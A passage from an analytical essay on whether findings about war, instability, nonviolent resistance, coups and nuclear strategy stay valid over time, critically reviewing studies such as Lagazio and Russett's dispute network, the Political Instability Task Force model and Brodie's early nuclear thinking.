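Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible turning point, he compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after that year. When he measured size by the raw number of battle deaths, the estimated probability of a decline, averaged over the different sizes, never rose above 37%. When he divided each war's deaths by the world's population at the time, the probability passed 66% (only about two-to-one odds) in 1940 and stayed above it, with 1947 as the most likely turning point.

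Both measures are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. Deaths relative to population approximate the average person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects to using them to judge whether the process that generates wars has changed, because dividing by world population assumes that wars grow in proportion to it. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has risen so much that this measure nearly always shows a decline, even if wars have stayed the same.

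Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states has an even stronger effect. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 190 states make 17,955, so if the number of states grew from 50 to 190 while the number of wars each decade stayed the same, wars per pair would fall nearly fifteenfold. Choices like this may help explain why *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* reports a more than tenfold fall in the rate of war after 1950, while Clauset sees no clear change in how often wars begin.

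The right measure of war for strategy depends on who is using it. A government estimating its own chance of war needs the rate for states like itself, which may change little when dozens of new states are created elsewhere. The total number of wars matters more to an international organisation that has to respond to every one.

### How a steady rate can hide changed causes

Even if Clauset is right that the number and size of wars have followed the same pattern since 1823, it would not follow that the lessons of 1823 hold today. Clauset calls the stability "a profound mystery", given how much populations, states, trade and weapons have changed, and he suggests two ways in which it could be misleading.

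One possible explanation for a stable global rate of war is that opposing trends cancel out. Alliances, trade and democracy may have made some wars less likely while other developments, such as the spread of nationalism, made others more likely. Another is that wars moved from one region to another. European powers settled into peace after 1945, while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If Europe went from six wars in twenty years to one, and the rest of the world went from four to nine, the total would stay at ten. The global base rate would be stable, but it would mislead anyone estimating the risk of war in either Europe or the rest of the world.

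We can learn little about the causes of wars from their random timing either. When many independent sources each produce an event only rarely, the combined events arrive almost at random, whatever the sources are. Phone calls reach a large exchange in this way, even though every caller has a different reason to ring. Ideological rivalries could replace border disputes as the main cause of war without detectably changing the gaps between wars, provided the total rate stayed about the same.

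More recent work makes a similar point about the size of wars. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how battle deaths changed from year to year within wars fought between 1946 and 2008. Each further year of fighting carried about a 10% chance that the death toll would roughly double or worse, and about a 1% chance that it would rise tenfold or more. They simulated wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a random change for each later year. The simulation used no information about why a war began, who fought it or with what weapons, yet one version closely matched the sizes of interstate wars since 1823.

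That version, however, used yearly changes borrowed from civil wars, because too few interstate wars had yearly figures to build a separate model. The researchers also multiplied the starting death tolls by 20 and, when this still produced too few of the very largest wars, let the intensity of fighting change twice in each year. The match therefore shows that random escalation could have produced the historical pattern, but other processes might have done so too. It also shows that the sizes of wars can look stable whatever causes them. Clauset and colleagues still describe claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars as controversial.

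### Do the causes of disputes carry over?

A more direct way to check whether causes have changed is to build a model on one era and test it on another. In *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, Lagazio and Russett trained a small neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting numerical weights) on cases from 1946 to 1992, which they treat as the Cold War period. They then tested it on the earlier period, 1885–1945, leaving out most of the years of the two world wars.

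Their question was part of a dispute over whether democracies are less likely to fight each other. As Lagazio and Russett describe it, Joanne Gowa had argued in 1999 that democracy reduced conflict only during the Cold War, because of special conditions such as nuclear weapons or the rivalry between two blocs. Russett and John Oneal held that it had done so throughout the twentieth century. If Gowa was right, a model trained on Cold War data should do badly on earlier decades.

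Each case was a pair of states in a given year. Lagazio and Russett included only neighbouring states and pairs with at least one major power, since other pairs rarely have the opportunity to fight. The network used eight facts from the year before to predict whether a militarised dispute would begin. Five concerned opportunity and power: whether the two states were allies, whether they shared a border, how far apart their capitals were, whether either was a major power, and how their strength compared. The other three were the level of democracy in the less democratic state, the importance of their trade to the less dependent one, and the number of international organisations to which both belonged.

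Disputes began in only about 3% of the Cold War cases, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. When Lagazio and Russett trained a network on the natural mix of cases, it labelled every pair peaceful, so it was right 97% of the time but useless for identifying disputes. They got better results with a training set of 564 disputes and 564 cases without one, and tested that network on the remaining cases.

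| | Cold War test cases | 1885–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes correctly flagged | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Peaceful cases correctly cleared | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| All cases in which a dispute began | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Flagged cases in which a dispute began | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Flagged cases compared with all cases | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |

Lagazio and Russett concluded that much the same causes operated before the Cold War, and that the pattern "remains highly representative across time and space". Their own figures indicate that the network fitted the earlier period less well than the Cold War, although they claimed it fitted significantly better.

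A network that flagged half of all cases at random would catch about half the disputes and wrongly flag about half the peaceful cases. The Cold War network did comfortably better than chance in its own era, but its advantage fell by nearly half in the earlier one. The last row of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows that a warning from the network nearly tripled the estimated risk of a dispute during the Cold War but did not quite double it before. The drop looks larger in the odds of a dispute, which were about 12 times as high for flagged cases as for cleared ones during the Cold War, but only 3.5 times as high before it.

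The claim of a better fit in the earlier period rests on a statistic called kappa, which measures how much better predictions match the facts than chance would. Kappa was 0.045 for the Cold War and 0.056 for the earlier period. But kappa tends to be lower when the event is rarer, and Lagazio and Russett made disputes artificially rare in their Cold War test by using 564 of the 892 disputes for training. That left disputes in 1.2% of the test cases, compared with 3.2% in the Cold War as a whole. At the 3.2% rate, the same network would have a kappa of about 0.11, roughly twice the figure for the earlier period.

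Changed causes may not explain all of the drop. The Cold War test cases came from the same years as the training cases, and often from the same pairs of states a year or two apart, which made the Cold War test unusually easy. Disputes before 1946 may also have been harder to predict by any method. Lagazio and Russett could have checked this by training a second network on the earlier period. If that network had also predicted only about 65% of disputes from that period, the causes might have been stable. If it had predicted 80%, the Cold War network must have learned relationships that did not hold before 1946.

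Their second argument for stability is that the same inputs mattered in both periods. When they switched off the trade input, the network caught no disputes in either era, and when they switched off democracy, it caught hardly any. However, all these tests used the same network, with weights learned from the Cold War, and a network that relies heavily on trade will do so whatever cases it is given. The results show how the network works, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused disputes in 1900.

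A model using eight simple facts, trained only on Cold War data, still identified nearly two-thirds of the disputes in a world without nuclear weapons, the United Nations or superpower rivalry. That is hard to explain if each era has wholly separate causes of conflict. Lagazio and Russett also took this as a reason to expect the pattern to continue in the twenty-first century. But the model lost nearly half its advantage when applied to an earlier period, and it might lose as much or more when applied to a later one.

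### Should each period have its own theory?

Some political scientists think it is a mistake to look for causes of conflict that hold across two centuries. Benjamin Fordham has argued for limiting theories of conflict to particular historical periods, and Libby Jenke and Christopher Gelpi argued in 2017 that the causes of conflict between states depend on the era. Lagazio and Russett found that the network was worse at recognising peaceful pairs of states before the Cold War, and suggested this was because democratic institutions had since matured and economies had become global. If so, the same score for democracy or trade described a weaker restraint in 1900 than in 1980. One attraction of a theory limited to a single period is that it does not have to assume that such scores always mean the same thing.

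Such a theory also rests on fewer cases. The 95 interstate wars are already too few to show whether the rate of large wars has halved, and dividing them into four or five periods would leave about 20 in each. With so few cases, chance variation could easily outweigh the gain from leaving out outdated wars.

A more serious danger is that scholars will draw the boundaries after seeing the data. If someone tests ten unrelated ways of dividing a record in which nothing changed, each at the usual 5% standard, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The long-peace debate has already produced candidate breaks in the 1830s, 1910, 1939, 1947, 1950, 1965 and 1994, and it is easy to find a famous event near any of them. Fagan and colleagues warn that some researchers have looked for breaks to support a hypothesis. They also warn that demanding a cause for every proposed break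 risks bias in the other direction, towards studies that find none.

The usual remedy is to choose the boundary between periods for reasons that don't depend on which wars came later. Nuclear weapons are a good reason of this kind to treat 1945 as a possible boundary, but everyone who proposes it now already knows that no world war followed. The only fully fair test of a proposed period uses events that have not happened yet. For large wars, that test could take until about 2100, on Clauset's estimate.

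Disputes provide evidence much faster. Lagazio and Russett's data contain about 19 new ones a year for 1946–92, so researchers who published a model today could learn within a decade or so whether it was losing accuracy. But what holds for disputes may not hold for wars. The findings on alliances after 1945 showed such a gap. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* found another when it repeated an earlier study of trade ties but replaced disputes with wars as the outcome, and the effect disappeared. This does not show that trade has no influence on wars, because they are so rare that a real effect could easily go undetected. It does mean that a model could predict disputes accurately for years without giving a government much reason to trust it about war.

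## Civil war, protest and coups: findings that stopped holding

Civil wars, coups and mass uprisings are far more common than wars between countries, so researchers can often learn within a decade or two whether a pattern in these events still holds. Several well-known patterns have weakened or reversed. The best-documented case is a statistical model of political instability that did very well in its original test and poorly in the decade after.

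### A model that worked for a decade

The model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of American scholars. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) wanted to identify countries that would become unstable two years later. They defined instability as civil war, genocide, the collapse of central government or a sharp turn away from democracy. They found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. Such episodes were rare, beginning in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

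They borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, they picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time. They then compared data on all four countries from two years before the onset and looked for the facts that best distinguished the unstable country from the other three.

The model classified about 80% of both groups correctly using only four facts: the type of regime, infant mortality relative to the world average, whether at least four neighbouring countries had major internal conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but institutions are flawed, and polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. Its odds of instability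 were about 37 times those of a full autocracy that matched it on the other three facts. Goldstone and colleagues found that income, population, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing useful once the model included regime type.

Goldstone and colleagues used this finding to advise that reformers who open up political competition should look for institutions that discourage factionalism, because a country on its way to democracy may pass through the most dangerous kind of regime.

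The researchers tested the model by imagining an analyst who had it in 1994 and who, each year, fitted its weights to earlier data only and ranked every eligible country by its risk two years ahead. Over 1995–2004, 18 of the 21 onsets (85.7%) occurred in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth. A random ranking would have put about 20% there. The top fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset, so only about 7% of the warnings were followed by one, compared with 0.3% of the country-years without a warning.

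The test was only partly out-of-sample, though. The imaginary analyst learned the weights from past data, but the real researchers had chosen the four variables and the regime categories after looking at data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were outside the data they used to build the model. The model identified three of those four, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to measure its accuracy.

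A later decade was a better test. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that only 35.3% of the onsets in 2005–2014 occurred in the model's top fifth. The model's advantage over a random ranking had shrunk by more than three-quarters. That was a steeper loss than Lagazio and Russett found when they applied their network of interstate disputes to an earlier era.

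### What could explain the decline

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two decades. A figure of 35.3% matches 6 onsets out of 17, and 17 would be a normal number for a decade. If the model's true hit rate had been the same in both decades, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 400. A random ranking would catch at least 6 of 17 onsets about one time in ten, so it is hard to be sure the model was still useful.

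Bowlsby and colleagues repeated the test without the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 and found that these events did not account for the decline. The uprisings were a more obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model rates full autocracy as one of the safest types of regime.

Another possibility is that the model was never as good as it looked. Goldstone and colleagues tried many variables and kept the ones that worked best, and a model chosen this way tends to do worse on new cases even if the world hasn't changed. This probably explains part of the drop, but not why the model's accuracy also varied a good deal over time and peaked in 1995–2004, as Bowlsby and colleagues found. Goldstone and colleagues also used data from the earlier decades to choose the variables, so the selection should have inflated the model's accuracy in those decades too.

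A change in the mix of countries can also lower a model's hit rate, even if the risk for each type of country stays the same. Suppose that 20 of the world's 100 countries are factional partial democracies with an 8% yearly risk of instability, and the other 80 have a risk of 0.5%. The fifth of countries that the model ranks as riskiest will then contain 80% of onsets. If 15 of the dangerous countries become safe, the top fifth will include 15 safe countries and its share of onsets will fall to 54%, although the model's risk estimate for every country is still correct.

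In the example, however, the hit rate falls because there are fewer onsets inside the top fifth, while the number outside it stays the same. The same would happen if governments had read the Task Force's warnings and prevented some of the crises. But if the count of 17 is right, the number of onsets outside the top fifth rose from 3 in the first decade to 11 in the second. Neither a safer mix of countries nor successful prevention would produce that rise. Luck could, with a probability of about 3%, but the risk seems to have risen in countries that the model rated as fairly safe.

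Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, but another model they replicated became more accurate over the same years. This is evidence that politics did not simply become harder to predict after 2004. It also means that a lesson's accuracy need not decline steadily with age, and a model that does badly in one decade may do better in the next.

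They also warned that a good forecast can be weaker evidence for a theory than it appears. Goldstone and colleagues had argued that successful prediction should raise our confidence in an explanation, and had urged scholars to pay more attention to political institutions and less to economic resources. If the test decade was the one in which institutions predicted instability best, the successful predictions gave much weaker support to a general theory.

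### Governments against insurgents

A government's chance of beating an insurgency has also changed, but over a century rather than a decade. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century, but during the twentieth they became less and less likely to win, or even to avoid making concessions. By 1970, the record no longer justified the expectation of victory that a colonial officer could reasonably hold in 1900.

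Lyall and Wilson mainly blame the way states built their armies after the First World War. Nineteenth-century soldiers moved on foot and got much of their food locally, so they dealt constantly with the population and learned who was who. Mechanised armies have more firepower, but they travel in vehicles and carry their own supplies, so they collect less information from local people. This makes it harder to tell insurgents from civilians and to reward or punish the right people.

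On this account, the change came mostly from how states equipped their armies, not from clever insurgents or new norms. States chose equipment for fighting other states, and it happened to make them worse at fighting insurgents. A government could therefore have noticed the danger by looking at its own army, before its enemies exposed it.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Lyall and Wilson compared two US Army divisions in Iraq in 2003–2004 and found support for it. Van Wie and Jacob Walden used the rotation of American and British units in Iraq to compare different kinds of force, and concluded that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how mechanised those forces are. If so, "mechanised armies lose to insurgents" is another lesson now missing one of its conditions, because a mechanised unit whose soldiers patrol on foot may learn as much as an infantry unit.

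In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) found no link between mechanisation and killings of civilians from 1989 to 2016. This weakens the argument that mechanised armies struggle to tell insurgents from civilians, since an army that cannot tell them apart might be expected to kill more civilians. It does not refute the argument, because mechanisation may also make an army better at fighting, and the two effects could cancel out. An army can also lose a war for lack of information without killing more civilians.

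In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) rejects explanations of counterinsurgency failure based on the army's structure and doctrine or on deadlier or more motivated insurgents. His subtitle places the origins of that failure in the colonial period. The wars of 1850 and 1970 were often different kinds of war. Many nineteenth-century cases were colonial campaigns by European powers, while in many later ones a government fought its own citizens or a foreign power tried to hold on to a country that expected independence.

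A change in the mix of wars could by itself cause a large fall in the government success rate. If governments win 85% of colonial campaigns against poorly armed opponents and 40% of other counterinsurgency wars in every period, a drop in the share of colonial campaigns from 80% to 10% cuts the overall success rate from 76% to about 45%. To separate this effect from a change in the odds of winning each kind of war, researchers have to compare similar wars from different periods. That is difficult when one kind, such as the colonial campaign, has almost disappeared.

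### Nonviolent campaigns

Learning by opponents is a much more plausible cause in the case of nonviolent resistance, where people try to bring down a government or win independence through strikes, demonstrations and non-cooperation. The main data come from Chenoweth, who also worked on the test of the instability model. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 628 mass campaigns with these aims between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their aim within a year of their peak.

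Many activists concluded from figures like these that nonviolence works, and works better than violence. It still works better, since violent campaigns have succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010, and the advantage of nonviolent campaigns has grown from about two to one to about four to one. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has nearly halved since the 1990s. Activists could still rely on the old lesson to choose between the two methods, but it would badly mislead them about whether to risk an uprising at all.

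| | Earlier | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | up to 65% (1990s) | under 34% |
| Average share of the population taking part at the peak | 2.7% (1990s) | 1.3% |
| Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe | 30–35% (1970s to 2010) | more than half |

One explanation is that governments learned. The mass uprisings of the 1980s often took rulers by surprise, but by 2010 any autocrat could study a long list of governments that had fallen this way. Waging Nonviolence (2017), summarising an earlier study by Chenoweth, lists three responses that regimes have refined: keeping the elite loyal, infiltrating and dividing opposition movements, and reinforcing their public claims to legitimacy. Each targets something that campaigns have relied on to win. A movement that hopes for defections from the army or business, for example, will struggle if the regime has kept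 both loyal.

Harsher violence against nonviolent campaigns is a weaker explanation for their falling success rate. According to Peace Science Digest, 80% of nonviolent campaigns met with some lethal violence in 1900–2006, and 92% did from 2007. Most of the campaigns that succeeded before 2007 had therefore faced lethal violence too, and a rise of 12 percentage points seems too small to explain why the success rate nearly halved. Mass killings of people in nonviolent campaigns had also become less frequent.

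By 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the campaigns themselves. They had become smaller, relied too heavily on demonstrations when strikes would have put more pressure on the regime, and often organised through social media. Online organising can draw a large crowd within days, but it leaves movements without the structures to plan and negotiate, and it makes surveillance easier. Movements had also become more willing to tolerate violent fringes, which give a government an excuse for a crackdown.

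Chenoweth also considered the argument that protesters lost American protection when the United States retreated from promoting democracy, and found it overstated. American support for democracy had always been inconsistent, and campaigns had depended more on mass participation and defections than on foreign governments. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because Chenoweth says the retreat accelerated with Donald Trump's election in 2016, and the success rate had already fallen by then.

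If Chenoweth is right, much of the fall in success rates is covariate shift. Small, poorly organised campaigns with violent fringes were always less likely to win, and there are now more of them. The lesson that large, disciplined movements tend to succeed could still be as accurate as it was.

The growing popularity of nonviolent resistance may have changed the mix of campaigns in the same direction. At least 96 nonviolent campaigns began in 2010–2019, compared with 60 in the previous record decade. Suppose that 60 of the 96 would have started in any decade and had a 50% chance of success, while the other 36 were hasty imitations with a 10% chance. The overall success rate would be 35%, close to the real figure, even if governments had learned nothing. Past successes would still be partly responsible for that rate, because they persuaded less prepared groups to try. Waging Nonviolence also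 mentions inadequate strategic skills among the growing number of groups that use these methods.

The campaigns' own failings are hard to separate from what governments have learned, because governments help to cause those failings. Chenoweth says governments often infiltrate movements to provoke violence at the margins. A dataset would record such a campaign as having a violent fringe, which looks like a weakness of the movement even if a police agent started the violence. Surveillance of online organising could similarly keep campaigns small.

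The best way to measure what governments have learned would be to compare campaigns from before and after 2010 that match in size, methods and discipline. If the recent ones still win less often, the odds have worsened even for the best-run movements. This comparison would understate the effect of learning if governments had also become better at stopping campaigns from growing large or staying disciplined.

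### Coups and the endings of civil wars

What usually followed a coup changed within a few years of the end of the Cold War, probably because outside powers changed what they would accept. In *Putsch for Democracy* (2008), Goemans and Marinov combined data on coups and elections. They found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed their leaders durably in power, while most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage about a later version of the research, puts the share at two-thirds of the countries that had a coup after 1991.

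Goemans and Marinov argue that the end of the Cold War produced an "electoral norm". Western governments had often tolerated military rulers who sided with them against the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union was gone, they had less reason to, and began pressing coup leaders to hold elections. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) again describes international pressure as crucial. The move to elections was strongest in countries that depended on Western aid, which fits this explanation.

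Seizing the presidential palace now led to a different result because the rules around it had changed, without either the plotters or their domestic opponents having to discover a better tactic. As with the rivalries discussed earlier, a fuller description of the situation might yield a generalization that holds in both periods. One possible example is "Coup leaders hold elections if the governments that pay their bills insist on it", but an analyst in 1989 would have had little chance to discover this because the donors rarely insisted.

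A change in which officers attempted coups may have contributed here too. Coups became much rarer after 1991. If officers who wanted to rule for decades expected to face voters soon, some of them probably never attempted a coup. A larger share of those who still did would then have been willing to hand over power. Elections after coups would become more common partly because the norm deterred the other officers, and comparing coups before and after 1991 would exaggerate how much outside pressure changed the behaviour of any one junta.

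Norms can change again. When soldiers overthrew Mali's government in 2012, the Monkey Cage post cited the finding as grounds for optimism, because Mali depended on Western aid. Mali held elections the following year. But the officers who seized power there in 2020 had still not held a competitive presidential election five years later. By then they had broken with France and turned to Russia for military support. Mali alone cannot show that the electoral norm has ended, but it fits the mechanism Goemans and Marinov propose, which should stop working when a junta can find a foreign backer that does not care about elections.

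Lise Howard and Alexandra Stark similarly argue that how civil wars end depends partly on the international politics of the time. During the Cold War, most ended when one side won. In the 1990s, negotiated settlements became much more common, as outside powers and the United Nations came to see them as the proper way to end a civil war. After the attacks of September 2001, governments were more reluctant to bargain with groups they considered terrorists, and settlements became less common again. On this view, the 1990s lesson that most civil wars can end through negotiation partly reflected that decade's diplomacy.

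A change in the mix of wars could explain the pattern here too. When the superpowers stopped financing their clients around 1990, many long wars lost their funding at about the same time, and exhausted armies may be readier to negotiate whatever the diplomats think. More of the wars after 2001 involved jihadist groups, whose aims leave less room for compromise. The case for norms would be stronger if similar wars ended differently in the two periods, but the end of superpower funding and the new diplomatic norm arrived together, so a fair comparison is hard to find.

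### How forecasters deal with change

The simplest way to cope with drift is to refit a model as new cases arrive. Goldstone and colleagues' imaginary analyst did this every year, but kept all the old cases. With more than a hundred past onsets in the data and about two new ones a year, even a complete change in the causes of instability would take decades to dominate the estimates. Using only the last ten years would make the model respond faster, but the analyst would have to estimate seven main weights from about 20 onsets. The army faced the same trade-off when it chose how many past episodes to average.

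Refitting the weights also doesn't add variables that the model leaves out. If food prices or social media began to matter after 2005, a model with four fixed inputs could not reflect that change, however often someone refitted it.

Many newer systems use far more data. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, combines records of protests and political violence with economic indicators, ratings of democracy and news reports for 2000–2023. The data cover 5,830 country-years, 11.4% of them unstable. The best of its five models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.95, which means that it gives a randomly chosen unstable country-year a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable one 95% of the time.

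The preprint's abstract does not specify whether the researchers tested the models on later years or on cases held out at random from the same years, so it does not establish that machine learning has solved the problem that the older model could not. Suppose they held out a random fifth of the cases, including 2015 for a country that was unstable from 2014 to 2016. There is a 96% chance that the training data would include that country's data for 2014, 2016 or both. Population, income and the quality of government change slowly, so the model could do well on 2015 by matching it to the same country's data from a neighbouring year. A forecaster in 2015 would not have had the data for 2016.

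Splitting the cases at random into training and test sets also hides changes over time, because both sets come from the same years. The model could score well even if the causes of instability had changed completely in 2012.

The accuracy of the two models is not directly comparable either, because instability is about six times as common in the new data as in the old. The new study must be using a broader definition, or counting years in which instability continued as well as years in which it began. Predicting that an unstable country will still be unstable next year is much easier than predicting a new crisis. Population and income per person are among the new model's main predictors, although Goldstone and colleagues found that both became insignificant once they accounted for regime type. This difference may mean that the causes of instability have changed, but it could also come from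 the different definitions and methods.

VIEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, comes closer to the right kind of test. It publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Its models also draw heavily on recent violence, so they can follow a war as it grows or fades, whatever its causes. This makes them fairly robust to changes in those causes. But Lucas's point about economic forecasters applies here too, because tracking a conflict closely does not show what a new policy would do to it. Recent deaths also give little warning of war in a country that has been at peace.

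Published forecasts also let their users notice a decline early. Somebody scoring the instability model from 2005 could have counted how many of the next five onsets it caught. The chance of it catching two or fewer was about 2% at the old hit rate of 85.7%, but about three in four at a hit rate of 35.3%. Five onsets would have taken about three years to occur, so a government that relied on the model would probably have had good reason to doubt it by 2008, more than ten years before Bowlsby and colleagues published their test.

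## Nuclear weapons and strategy without precedents

Nuclear strategists have never been able to check their predictions against outcomes as conflict forecasters can. Within months of the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, a few writers were arguing that much of what armed forces had learned about great-power war no longer applied. This is the best-documented case of a technology that was said to cancel earlier lessons, but it is difficult to settle because no nuclear war has tested the claim.

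### Brodie's argument

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he put sea power aside within days and began a book on nuclear strategy. A draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) was circulating by February, and General Eisenhower had a copy.

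Brodie started from the fact that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world. Ordinary bombing would have required at least 500 bomber flights to do to Hiroshima what one aircraft had done.

Many officers expected someone to find a defence against the atomic bomb. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October 1945 that there had never yet been a weapon without a counter, and Luttwak later built the same regularity into his theory. Brodie answered that past counters had only been partial. On the best day of Britain's defence against the V-1 flying bomb, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101 bombs and four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, the same rate of interception would not have protected the city.

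A defence that stopped 96% of attackers in 1944 might stop 96% again. But the lesson that such a defence protects a city held only because a single hit did limited damage, a condition nobody had needed to mention.

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that existing factories could bring the price of a bomb down to about $1 million, less than the cost of two heavy bombers. Brodie reasoned that an attacker who needed 500 hits to wreck an enemy's industry could therefore build 5,000 bombs and still succeed after losing nine in ten. A single bomb also did enough damage to justify losing the aircraft that carried it, so bombers could fly one way, and every great power could reach every other's cities from its own territory. Brodie concluded that the Pacific war's lessons about seizing forward bases had become misleading. He also argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's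 economy, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000.

Oppenheimer called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, but Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, his other chapter in the book, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. If the enemy could retaliate, the attacker would lose its own cities a few hours or days after destroying the enemy's, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief that there was one, was enough to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that the main purpose of America's military establishment had until then been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

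For deterrence to work, the retaliatory force had to survive the first blow. Brodie wanted it dispersed and partly underground, with its own communications and a commander who could act if the government had been destroyed. The other forces would have to fight with the men and weapons they already had, because no factories would be left to equip new armies. He did not think the bomb made war impossible. It might deter attacks on great powers without preventing crises, and a ruler might exploit the horror of atomic war for blackmail, much as Hitler had exploited the fear of war in the 1930s.

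Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) says that Brodie made some incorrect predictions but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. He thought the bomb was inherently massive and that research would not make it much smaller, but by the early 1960s the US Army had a warhead that weighed about 23 kilograms. He also expected the navy to have no considerable role in a war of atomic bombs, but submarines became the hardest part of the retaliatory force to find. His deductions from what the bomb did to a city have held up much better than his forecasts of how the technology would develop.

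### How strategists worked without cases

Generals had no experience of fighting a nuclear war, and neither did the economists and mathematicians who began to advise them in the 1950s. *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (Keay and Peters, 2025), a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, argues for planning for limited nuclear war but concedes that any conclusions about it are still provisional because nobody has ever fought one.

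Deduction was one substitute for experience. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Brodie's argument leaves open how a government could make a believable threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute if the war would destroy both sides. Schelling answered that a government can threaten to raise the *risk* of a war that neither side wants, for instance by sending troops into a confrontation it might not be able to control. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

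Suppose two states are in a stand-off over a city. The first would gain 10 by winning and lose 90 in a nuclear war. If its opponent will give way unless war breaks out first, it gains on average by standing firm as long as the total risk of war is below 10%. The second would gain 5 by winning and lose 95 in a war, so its limit is 5%. As the risk rises, the second state should back down first. The threat is believable because neither government has to decide to start a nuclear war.

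The example shows what to look for, such as which side cares more and how well each controls its forces, but not how large the risks are. There is no record from which to estimate whether putting bombers on alert adds a 0.1% or a 5% risk of war, and a government that guesses wrongly may unknowingly take more risk than it meant to accept.

Researchers still work this way. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram presents a formal model in which extra conventional forces change both the balance of power and how long a war would last, which in turn changes the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. He finds that taking this risk into account may call for larger conventional forces, although one might expect the nuclear danger to reduce the need for them. Whether it does for any actual pair of states depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

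Analysts could still measure some quantities. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute with Air Force funding, compared ways of basing American bombers. They found that a surprise attack could destroy many of the bombers on their overseas airfields, so retaliation was less automatic than people supposed. They used data on aircraft ranges, warning times and the effects of explosions, and didn't need evidence from a past nuclear war. Like the staff officer with the night-vision tests, they could work out part of an effect before anyone had seen it in battle.

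Nuclear strategy also depended on estimates of conventional forces. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office in the 1960s, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the beliefs that the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and that the Soviet bloc had overwhelming superiority on land. Sceptics such as General Maxwell Taylor asked how the Soviet side could have such a huge army when its population was not that much larger. Overestimating the number of Soviet divisions could push a government towards relying on nuclear weapons, and it could not correct that mistake with a theory of deterrence.

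Strategists used war games to invent cases. When Schelling ran games about a Berlin crisis for American officials in 1961, the players were so reluctant to escalate that the organisers struggled to bring about even a large conventional battle. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 game that involved the actual secretary of defence, limited nuclear strikes grew into an all-out exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. Without a real war for comparison, it is hard to say which players behaved more like a government would. Keay and Peters see new possibilities in war games and AI, but somebody still has to decide how the simulated enemy reacts to a nuclear strike, without knowing how a real one would. Schelling valued games for a more modest reason, which was that an opposing player may think of something that would never occur to even a clever person working alone.

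Real crises are the closest thing strategists have to cases, and there have been few serious ones. Many American officials came away from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believing that careful, graduated pressure had worked. Thirty years later they learned that Soviet troops in Cuba had possessed nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which the Americans planning an invasion had not known. The danger had been greater than they realised. A lesson can therefore go out of date because historians find new documents, even if the world has not changed.

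### The nuclear revolution and its critics

The fullest statement of this line of thought is *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. His theory applies once two states each have a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could devastate the enemy's society. With nuclear weapons, the losing side can still destroy the winning side, so military victory no longer protects the winner.

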